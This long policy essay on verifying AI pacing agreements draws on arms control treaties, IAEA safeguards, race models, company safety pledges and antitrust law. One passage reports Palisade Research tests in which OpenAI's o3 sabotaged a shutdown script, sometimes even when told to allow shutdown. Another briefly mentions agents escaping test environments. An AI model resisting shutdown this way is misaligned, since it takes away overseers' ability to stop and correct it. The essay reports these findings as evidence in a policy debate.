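Both countries did reduce their deployed forces. But they could still use the inspections of an older treaty, START, until December 2009. A new verified treaty replaced the Moscow Treaty in February 2011, almost two years before the deadline for the reductions. The Moscow Treaty's limit never applied without some other agreement in force, so the episode can't show whether an unverified limit would have held.

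The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest case for this view. In 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States after a review found them slow, unpredictable and of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. The convention followed in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can consult the other parties or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

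The United States destroyed its biological weapons stocks publicly and let the Soviet health minister visit a converted facility. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own program, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program, and Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

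That history counts against the whistleblower calculation. The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, yet 17 years passed between the signing of the convention and Pasechnik's defection. Many employees knew only their own part of the work, and talking was extremely dangerous. An employee of a US company who wants to report a breach can turn to journalists, courts and other employers. Leaks may therefore be a tolerable substitute for inspection in an agreement among US companies, but they are a much poorer one in an agreement that includes an authoritarian state.

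Defenders can still say that the convention did some good, since it turned one country's renunciation into a rule that most of the world accepted. The Soviet violation also did the United States less harm than it might have, because the United States had given up weapons it didn't much want. It is also unclear whether more openness would have changed Soviet behavior. Sergei Rogov, who directed a Russian institute for the study of the United States, later said that the Soviet military would not have believed US assurances whatever the Americans did to prove them. Even so, it is hard to find a clearer example of a major power signing an unverified ban, seeing an advantage in breaking it, and hiding the violation for years.

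### How coordinated pausing relies on checking

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) applies these ideas to AI companies. A developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone design a biological weapon. If the model fails the test, the developer stops training and deploying it, stops work on similar models, and holds back related publications. Other developers learn of the result and pause their similar work. They resume after an investigation, once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

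The four versions of the scheme differ mainly in who does the checking and what happens after a breach.

| Version | Who tests the models | Who looks for breaches | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, or an outsider it chooses | Nobody in particular; whistleblowers may speak up | Public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | A third party that the developers commission | The other developers | Contractual penalties, with an arbitrator to settle disputes |
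| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the developers | The auditor, through its access to the models | Whatever the audit contracts provide |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator with powers to investigate | Fines |

Of the versions Alaga and Schuett consider, voluntary pausing is the closest to an agreement without verification, and they would "strictly prefer" any of the others. They favor it only as a stopgap, because it is flexible and can start at once. Even this version needs some evidence, since the public can't press a company to pause over a test result that the company never publishes. A developer that runs its own tests can also run them so that the model stays below the danger threshold.

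The pausing agreement adds legal force, but a company may decide that paying the penalty is cheaper than stopping, and courts in many countries won't readily order it to do more than pay. Alaga and Schuett considered the mutual auditor especially promising because it would apply the same tests to everyone and developers might accept it. But the auditor has to know that it tested the model that the developer deploys. OpenAI deployed a different version of GPT-4 from the one outsiders had audited. A regulator could check the most, but passing a law takes time, and companies may lobby to weaken it.

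Developers might also abuse the trigger for a pause. One in the lead could falsely report a dangerous capability to stop its rivals from advancing, and one that is behind might welcome a pause that lets it catch up. Developers therefore have to verify the reports as well as the pauses, unless they are willing to stop whenever a competitor reports a danger.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

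AI companies have already made similar voluntary promises, and researchers have tried to grade how well they kept them. In 2023 the Biden White House secured eight commitments from 15 companies on matters such as outside testing, protection of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. The White House did not set up a system to monitor compliance.

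Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each one against what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in about 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple.

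All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is also good marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic showed that it had a program to detect insider threats. On the security of model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none of the others scored above 66.7%.)

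The study measured disclosure, so it can't establish that companies keep the promises that suit them and neglect the rest. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores zero, and some companies have good reasons for secrecy. A high score is also ambiguous. Some companies received full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Others may have done what they would have done without the commitments. The low scores are therefore good evidence that outsiders couldn't tell whether companies had kept their word, but they do little to establish that companies broke it.

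The promises made around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul were more demanding. Twenty companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. The deadline, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check online whether a company had published a framework. Yet *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not, including all three Chinese signatories.

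Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks that companies did publish against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. These standards are demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%. The grades cover what the documents commit companies to and do not measure whether companies followed them. Many commitments were also too vague to check. For instance, companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, and often did not make clear who would decide.

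More recently, a panel of experts reviewed nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). None earned more than a C+ overall or a D+ on existential safety, the category for the most extreme risks. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's overall score rose from 2.64 to 2.66 in a year, on a scale where 4.0 is an A, and OpenAI's rose from 2.10 to 2.28. The number of indicators changed between editions, so these small gains may not reflect real improvement.

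Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the same reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic's change drew particular attention because its pledge had been among the firmest. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that unilateral pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

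Verification could not have directly prevented this, because Anthropic changed its promise openly and an inspector can only hold a company to the promise it has made. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of AI governance, identifies this as a general weakness of voluntary commitments: companies define safety, judge their own compliance, and revise the terms when they like. It acknowledges that several companies have delayed or restricted releases because of their own tests, so the commitments aren't empty.

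The new condition does give some support to the case for verification, because it concerns what competitors are doing. A company that will pause only when it is well ahead needs to know how far behind its competitors are, counting their unreleased models. It might also be willing to pause without a lead if it could confirm that the others had paused too.

### Where little checking is enough

These cases suggest that an agreement needs little verification if cheating brings little gain. This was true of the 1991 cuts and of the US side of the biological weapons ban. Agreements also need fewer special arrangements for verification if breaches are visible anyway. For example, a company that promises not to release a model to the public can hardly break that promise in secret. But visibility helps only if someone is prepared to respond. Everyone could see that eight companies had failed to publish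 their Seoul frameworks, but the companies apparently suffered little for it.

A cap on compute for capability research is different because cheating could bring a large gain and would happen inside a data center. The same goes for a promise to wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

Amodei argues that slowing AI progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. If so, a developer would gain less by cheating on such a limit than on a full pause, and a lower chance of detection might be enough to deter cheating. However, a modest limit may also make everyone only slightly safer, so developers would lose less if cheating caused the agreement to collapse. The required chance of detection depends on the ratio of the gain from cheating to the loss from collapse, so a smaller agreement isn't automatically easier to keep.

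Those who would go ahead anyway can reasonably reply that waiting for verification is risky too. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START in July 1991, about nine years after they began negotiating it. Two months later Bush announced his cuts to tactical nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev responded within eight days. Had Bush insisted on inspections first, the Soviet Union would probably have collapsed before the two sides agreed on how to count the warheads. If AI development is moving as fast as the companies say, demanding complete verification could delay every agreement until it no longer mattered. A party that never wanted an agreement could also make that demand in bad faith.

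An unverified step can lead to a verified one. Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests did not persuade the United States to stop its own, but it helped revive talks on testing, and in 1988 the two countries ran a joint experiment in verifying the size of nuclear tests. Two treaties signed in the 1970s finally came into force in 1990.

In other cases, the second step never comes. In his 1991 reply to Bush, Gorbachev offered to negotiate a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical nuclear weapons. The United States wasn't ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union broke up within three months. No treaty has limited those weapons since, and outsiders still have to estimate how many Russia kept.

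## The case that verification would fail, cost too much or backfire

Inspectors would have to enter Russia's storage depots to count the tactical warheads it kept, and they would also learn there how Russia guards and moves its weapons. A Russian general could refuse for that reason even if Russia had kept every promise. Critics of AI verification expect similar refusals at data centers, and some doubt that inspectors would catch cheating even if they were admitted.

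### Detection, cheating and the value of a lead

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Their argument has three premises.

The first is about detection. Arms control counts and caps weapons, but people can use the same AI model for legal work, phishing and protein design in a single day, and an inspector would find nothing different on the shelves. They conclude that meaningful verification is "almost impossible" against an adversary. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, working from one author's conversation with it.)

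Second, they expect China to sign an agreement and break it. US companies would mostly comply because US courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers didn't. Third, they think the US lead is worth protecting. China is behind in advanced models and the chips to run them, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and to advance as fast as possible.

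The first two premises hardly matter if the third is right, because a country that expects to win the race and keep the prize would rather race than have everyone hold back, and inspections can't change that preference. Otherwise, better tools might reduce the problem that the first two describe.

The detection premise is stronger for the use of models than for their training, which needs chips, buildings and a lot of electricity. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on tracking those chips. They cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Evasion of this kind would undermine a treaty, but it also undermines export controls. A defender of their position could answer that a partly evaded export ban still slows China somewhat, whereas under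 a treaty that China evaded, the United States would slow down and China would not.

The historical evidence cited against verification is mixed. Other powers knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to respond, so the failure was in enforcement, not detection. The secret Soviet biological weapons program is stronger evidence, although the treaty it violated had no inspectors.

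Dodge and Hochberg also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. They take this behavior seriously but still recommend maximum speed. A lead is worth much less to a country that can't control what it builds, so their third premise holds only if the United States learns to control its AI systems while racing.

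Parties usually want inspections because they expect a rival to cheat. Hostility doesn't rule out agreements, since a review of past arms control in War on the Rocks found that states have agreed to it in tense periods as well as calmer ones. The harder problem is that the parties may be unable to tolerate inspections good enough to make trust unnecessary.

### A floor and a ceiling for access

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though arming is expensive and limits could save them both money. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state can let its rival carry out inspections.

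The model describes bargaining between one state that might arm and another that monitors it. If monitoring had no side effects, the two could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal. It would therefore risk nothing by agreeing, and both states would save the cost of arming.

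An inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Any deal with inspections must allow enough access that cheating isn't worthwhile, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better by abandoning the deal and exploiting what it had learned. If deterring cheating requires more access than that limit allows, no deal is possible.

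The prisoner's dilemma scores used earlier illustrate this. Each party scores 3 per quarter under mutual restraint and 1 in a race. If the parties expect the race to last five quarters, the chance of catching a cheater in each quarter, q, must be at least 12.5% to deter cheating that scores 4, and at least 87.5% to deter cheating that scores 10.

Suppose that inspections with detection probability q also reveal secrets that add cq to the inspecting side's score in each quarter of a resumed race. That side gets 3 per quarter if it stays in the deal and 1 + cq if it leaves, so it stays only if q is at or below a ceiling of 2/c.

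| Value of the exposed secrets (c) | Ceiling on q | Cheating scores 4 (floor 12.5%) | Cheating scores 10 (floor 87.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Any q from 12.5% to 100% works | Any q from 87.5% to 100% works |
| 4 | 50% | Any q from 12.5% to 50% works | Nothing works |
| 20 | 10% | Nothing works | Nothing works |

In the bottom row, the parties fail even though catching one cheater in eight would be enough to deter. More inspections wouldn't help them. They would need inspections that give less away. (The example ignores a smaller effect in the other direction: a party whose secrets are exposed would do worse in a resumed race, so it would have more reason not to get caught.)

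Sometimes a state can get the minimum verification it needs without entering the other's territory. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies and journalists could watch under construction for years. They didn't agree to limit aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard." Similarly, an AI company that fully complied with a pacing agreement might still resist inspections if they would reveal that its security is worse than customers believe or that its next model is further behind than investors think.

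In Iraq, the trade-off may have contributed to a war. The Special Security Office was responsible for hiding weapons programs and also for protecting Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors who examined the office or the palaces could have learned how to overthrow him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents do that. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and US officials took this as a sign of guilt, although Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war wouldn't have happened. Their claim is hard to test because so much else divided the two governments, but the case is a good reason not to treat a refusal as proof of cheating.

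The arms races in the study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may have caused only part of that spending.

### What an inspector would learn about AI

The trade-off is worse when inspectors have to look closely and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Mark Daley, in War on the Rocks, draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to contrast missile silos, which are easy to see and have no civilian use, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A training cluster falls between the two because it is a large industrial installation but can serve paying customers one day and an intelligence agency the next. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) also covers dual-use technology.

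Model weights are probably the secret a company least wants to lose, since anyone who copies them has the model. An inspector checking a compute cap doesn't need the weights, and an evaluator can test a model without them by sending it questions. But the answers can also be worth stealing, because a rival can train its own model on them. Dodge and Hochberg believe that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly did this with the outputs of Western models.

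Training methods are harder to protect. To tell whether a job was capability research or safety research, an auditor may have to read the code, look at the results and ask what the researchers were trying to do. A valuable idea might fit in one sentence, and an auditor who later worked for a competitor would still know it. Checking that a company waits before using a new model for research would be less intrusive.

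The number of chips in a data center and the way they are connected are commercial secrets that a company would want to keep from competitors. A hostile government could also use these details to choose targets, and may learn from them how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and which buildings do military work.

Narrow reports can also reveal sensitive information when combined. Daley warns that a series of usage totals could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that outages could show how reliable a country's chips are. An adversary could combine these with satellite images, power consumption and hiring records, then analyze the stored data again in five years with better AI. The inspected state therefore has to judge the risk of access by the most damaging thing anyone might ever infer from it.

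Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which makes its rival less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can make this worse because it also improves spying. In 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number followed from what seismologists could detect, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. However, the talks had other sticking points, and Daley does not estimate how strong the loop would be for AI.

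Daley's analysis assumes that both governments want early warning of each other's training runs. He writes that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," and allows that a country expecting a large and lasting advantage from its lead would have no incentive to participate. War on the Rocks and Dodge and Hochberg agree on this but disagree about what to do. Daley wants joint technical tests to begin before governments settle their negotiating positions, in the hope of making inspections less revealing.

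### Inspectors who reveal less

The parties could use a neutral inspector who sees everything and reports only whether each of them complied. This would reduce c in the table above. Coe and Vaynman think it could in principle avoid the trade-off altogether, provided that both sides trust the inspector to report violations and keep everything else secret. That condition is demanding, since the United States reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. It is easier to meet among companies in one country, where a court can punish an auditor who leaks.

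They could also negotiate managed access, which lets inspectors see only what they need, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at missile plants. Daley would also let the inspected party check what information the monitoring collected, kept and passed on. He calls this filterability, and says it remains conjecture whether it can be achieved against a hostile state.

Cryptographic tools might eventually let a data center operator prove that its training runs stayed under a limit without revealing anything else. But even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the inspector chooses the questions. Suppose a company has used somewhere between zero and 1,024 units of compute. An inspector could ask whether the total is above 512, then keep halving the remaining range, and find the total to within one unit in ten questions. The parties would have to fix the questions in advance and limit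 how often anyone can ask them. They would also still need to look for undeclared chips, which the proofs would not cover.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

Suppose that inspectors could see everything and nobody exploited it militarily. Some models suggest that the information itself could still be dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as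 a disaster.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.25, it accepts a 75% chance of disaster, because any more caution would risk losing. If teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams take the most risk, but they win only when the others are weak too.

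Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance, in which developers don't know even their own capability, is never worse than the alternatives. But the step that matters most for verification is from knowing only their own capability to also knowing their rivals'. That step tends to raise the risk when enmity is high or differences in capability are large, and it lowers the risk in the third row, where both are smaller.

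In this model, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time at m = 1 and 95% of the time at m = 6. In a less decisive race, cutting corners buys less, so even close rivals are more careful.

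Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive and the rivals are very hostile. In one example, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at m = 6. Below that value, it makes the race safer, mainly because states with very different capabilities learn of the gap and compete less.

The 1950s missile race illustrates the benefit of openness. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up its own force, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. A credible count might have calmed the race. On the other hand, the United States sped up its own satellite program after the launch of Sputnik showed that a close rival had got ahead.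 Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to show the model's effects, so the cases don't test it.

The AI race of 2026 may well be in the dangerous region. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably see a race as highly decisive when they expect rapid progress, and the leading companies say they expect it. There is also plenty of enmity between the United States and China.

But the dangerous information in both models is how capable a rival is, and neither model includes an agreement to comply with. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information can play a different role when states can make agreements and base their behavior on what others do. A report that a company stayed under its compute cap reveals far less about how close it is to the lead than its test scores do. The limits that Pachocki proposed, based on how well a model predicts text, would expose how capable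 each model is unless the tester reported only whether it was over the limit.

### The antitrust problem

Companies also face legal risks that could deter them from discussing an agreement, since even a weak lawsuit can make their lawyers wary of further meetings. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that within nine days of Amodei's September essay, a lawsuit accused the four developers of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers.

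Exchanging sensitive information with competitors and agreeing with them to slow down are separate antitrust risks. Holland & Knight warn that a promise to slow down together would look much worse to a court than joint safety research in which every company sets its own timetable. Framing an agreement as joint research might reduce the legal risk, but the companies would no longer be committing to slow down together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a US law that shields some joint research, offers only partial protection.

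Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to get an exemption through Congress. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, described a broader request for protection that would let companies coordinate a slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption and new regulations together, because they could use both to keep out challengers (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse." Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules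 behind a waiver.

Others think companies don't need an antitrust exemption. Altman said OpenAI could start addressing safety without one, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern, and that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. It also discusses a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats.

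This view seems right about sharing safety information but much weaker on pacing. The 2014 statement covers information such as attack signatures, and Mondaq cautions that it may not settle whether companies can coordinate on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Companies could probably tell each other how an agent escaped from a test environment, but it is much less clear that they could agree on how many chips to withhold from capability research.

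A company can ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration in advance, though a favorable answer wouldn't stop a private plaintiff from suing. A neutral auditor would help companies exchange information. Embedded evaluators are easier still, since each company can invite them in on its own.

The safest way to impose the slowdown itself is probably for the government to set the limit by law, because companies don't make an agreement with each other merely by obeying the same law. That would answer Gomez's objection to rules written under a waiver, but only part of Ferguson's, because large developers could still lobby for limits and inspections that smaller competitors would struggle to afford.

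## What the arms control record shows

A government can impose the same limit on every developer in its own country, but not on developers abroad. Arms control treaties are the closest precedents for limits that have to hold in both the United States and China. Under some of them, hostile states inspected each other's missile bases for years. The treaties are therefore a fair test of whether rivals can tolerate verification, though it is harder to tell from them whether rivals need it.

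### Counting treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University in Sweden maintains a database of 128 arms control agreements, the oldest from 1817. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days searching it for lessons about AI. Their write-ups are short and were produced quickly, but they cover far more treaties than the handful usually cited.

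*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of the arms control agreements it covers have no oversight of any kind. States therefore often sign agreements without verification, though this figure doesn't measure how often they comply. States concluded 17 agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

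*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 verification mechanisms, such as different types of inspection, in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and sorts them by who does the inspecting. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 99 mechanisms but counts 31 agreements. It finds that the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties but only about half of those in multilateral treaties, where an international body handles the rest.

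Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, partly because members would otherwise have to arrange so many inspections among themselves. If each of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention inspected all the others, there would be 37,056 pairings to schedule. Six AI companies would have only 30, so this reason has less bearing on a small agreement.

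*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The scores depended most on the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, then on whether inspections start automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover. The independence of the inspectors and provisions on national technical means counted for less. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. The highest scores went to START I (58.7), New START (56.8), the INF Treaty (53.7) and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal (48.8).

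The team attributes the exceptions to politics. In its view, the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on strict verification because each had the same incentive and ability to demand it. That may be right, but the score doesn't measure politics, so the team inferred this explanation after seeing the results. Three of the top four treaties also involve the same two countries, so they are closer to a single case than to three independent ones.

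The score also depends heavily on what the team chose to count. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, gets 18.8, more than the 17.4 for the Antarctic Treaty, which lets parties inspect each other's stations at any time. A high score doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last. None of the four highest-scoring agreements was still operating in 2026, while the Antarctic Treaty remains in force.

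### The 1963 test ban and SALT

Counts of provisions also can't show why negotiators chose them. In several cases, negotiators started with what they could detect and wrote the rule to match it.

After the dispute over inspections held up a complete ban on nuclear tests, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to ban them in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect from aircraft, and one under water sends sound across an ocean. But a small underground explosion could be mistaken for an earthquake with the instruments of the time, so the treaty did not ban underground tests.

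After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which greatly reduced fallout. But the United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. An AI agreement that covered only training runs large enough to notice from outside could have a similar result. Developers might move their effort into smaller runs, or get more out of existing models by giving them more compute when they answer.

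The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed in 1972, relied on national technical means for verification. The United States and the Soviet Union could use satellites to count missile silos and watch shipyards where submarines were under construction, but not to count the warheads on each missile. They therefore froze the number of launchers. Both then fitted their missiles with multiple warheads, and by the end of the decade they had far more warheads than in 1972. A cap on chips has the same weakness, because better training methods get more capability out of each chip.

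AI negotiators could easily copy one provision of SALT, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses in the database against interference and seven against concealment, all in bilateral treaties. Two governments could similarly promise not to disguise data centers or their power supplies, and neither would have to admit inspectors.

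### Living beside the missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Satellites weren't sufficient to verify the ban, partly because the treaty allowed the Soviet Union to keep a longer-range missile, the SS-25, that resembled the banned SS-20. Thirty American inspectors therefore lived beside the missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

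At missile bases, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 without learning too much about the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the solution, a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the neutron patterns differed. Inspectors could identify the missile while learning very little else. This is good evidence that inspections can be useful without exposing too much, although the method depended on a convenient physical difference between the missiles.

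The treaty also set the limit at zero. One banned missile anywhere was a violation, so inspectors who found one didn't need to know the total. An agreement that banned all training runs above a certain size would have the same advantage over one that limited capability research to 5% of a company's chips.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, but the treaty stayed in force until 2019. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Years of complaints failed to get Russia to give the missile up, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Continued inspections might well have missed the missile, because the monitors at Votkinsk watched for ballistic missiles and the cruise missile was developed elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the United States tested a missile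 the treaty would have banned sixteen days after the treaty ended.

### How nuclear safeguards check a continuing process

Checking that an AI company's controls operated is much more like checking that no plutonium goes missing from a working fuel plant than like inspecting missiles. Plutonium moves through the plant's pipes and tanks every day and changes form along the way, whereas a missile stays the same between inspections.

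Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to place all their nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

The main tool is bookkeeping. The operator records what enters and leaves each part of a plant, and periodically measures what is there. Inspectors check the records, take measurements of their own, and calculate the material unaccounted for:

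opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant begins with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should have 220 kg left. If it measures 217 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. They may be stuck in the pipes, the measurements may be wrong, or someone may have taken them.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, they can rely on their last measurement of what is inside. A camera over a storage pond records whether anyone moved fuel out of it. If a seal is broken or the recording has a gap, the inspectors have to measure the material again, although neither proves theft.

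A gap in the records would be a bigger problem for an AI auditor than for a nuclear inspector. The inspector can still weigh the remaining plutonium, but if three days of chip use go unrecorded, the auditor can't measure them later because computing leaves no stock of material behind. Records of AI work would therefore need more protection against loss and tampering than nuclear records do.

The IAEA also has to decide how much missing material matters and how soon it must find out. It defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded," allowing for losses in processing. It also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into weapon components. An earlier edition of its glossary gives the detection goals, which apply where the agency hasn't concluded that a state has no undeclared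 material.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

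The detection time should roughly match the conversion time, according to IAEA guidance quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. For metal it doesn't come close. A state could take plutonium metal the day after an inspection and have finished components about three weeks before the next one. (It would still have to assemble the weapon, and the estimate leaves out transport.)

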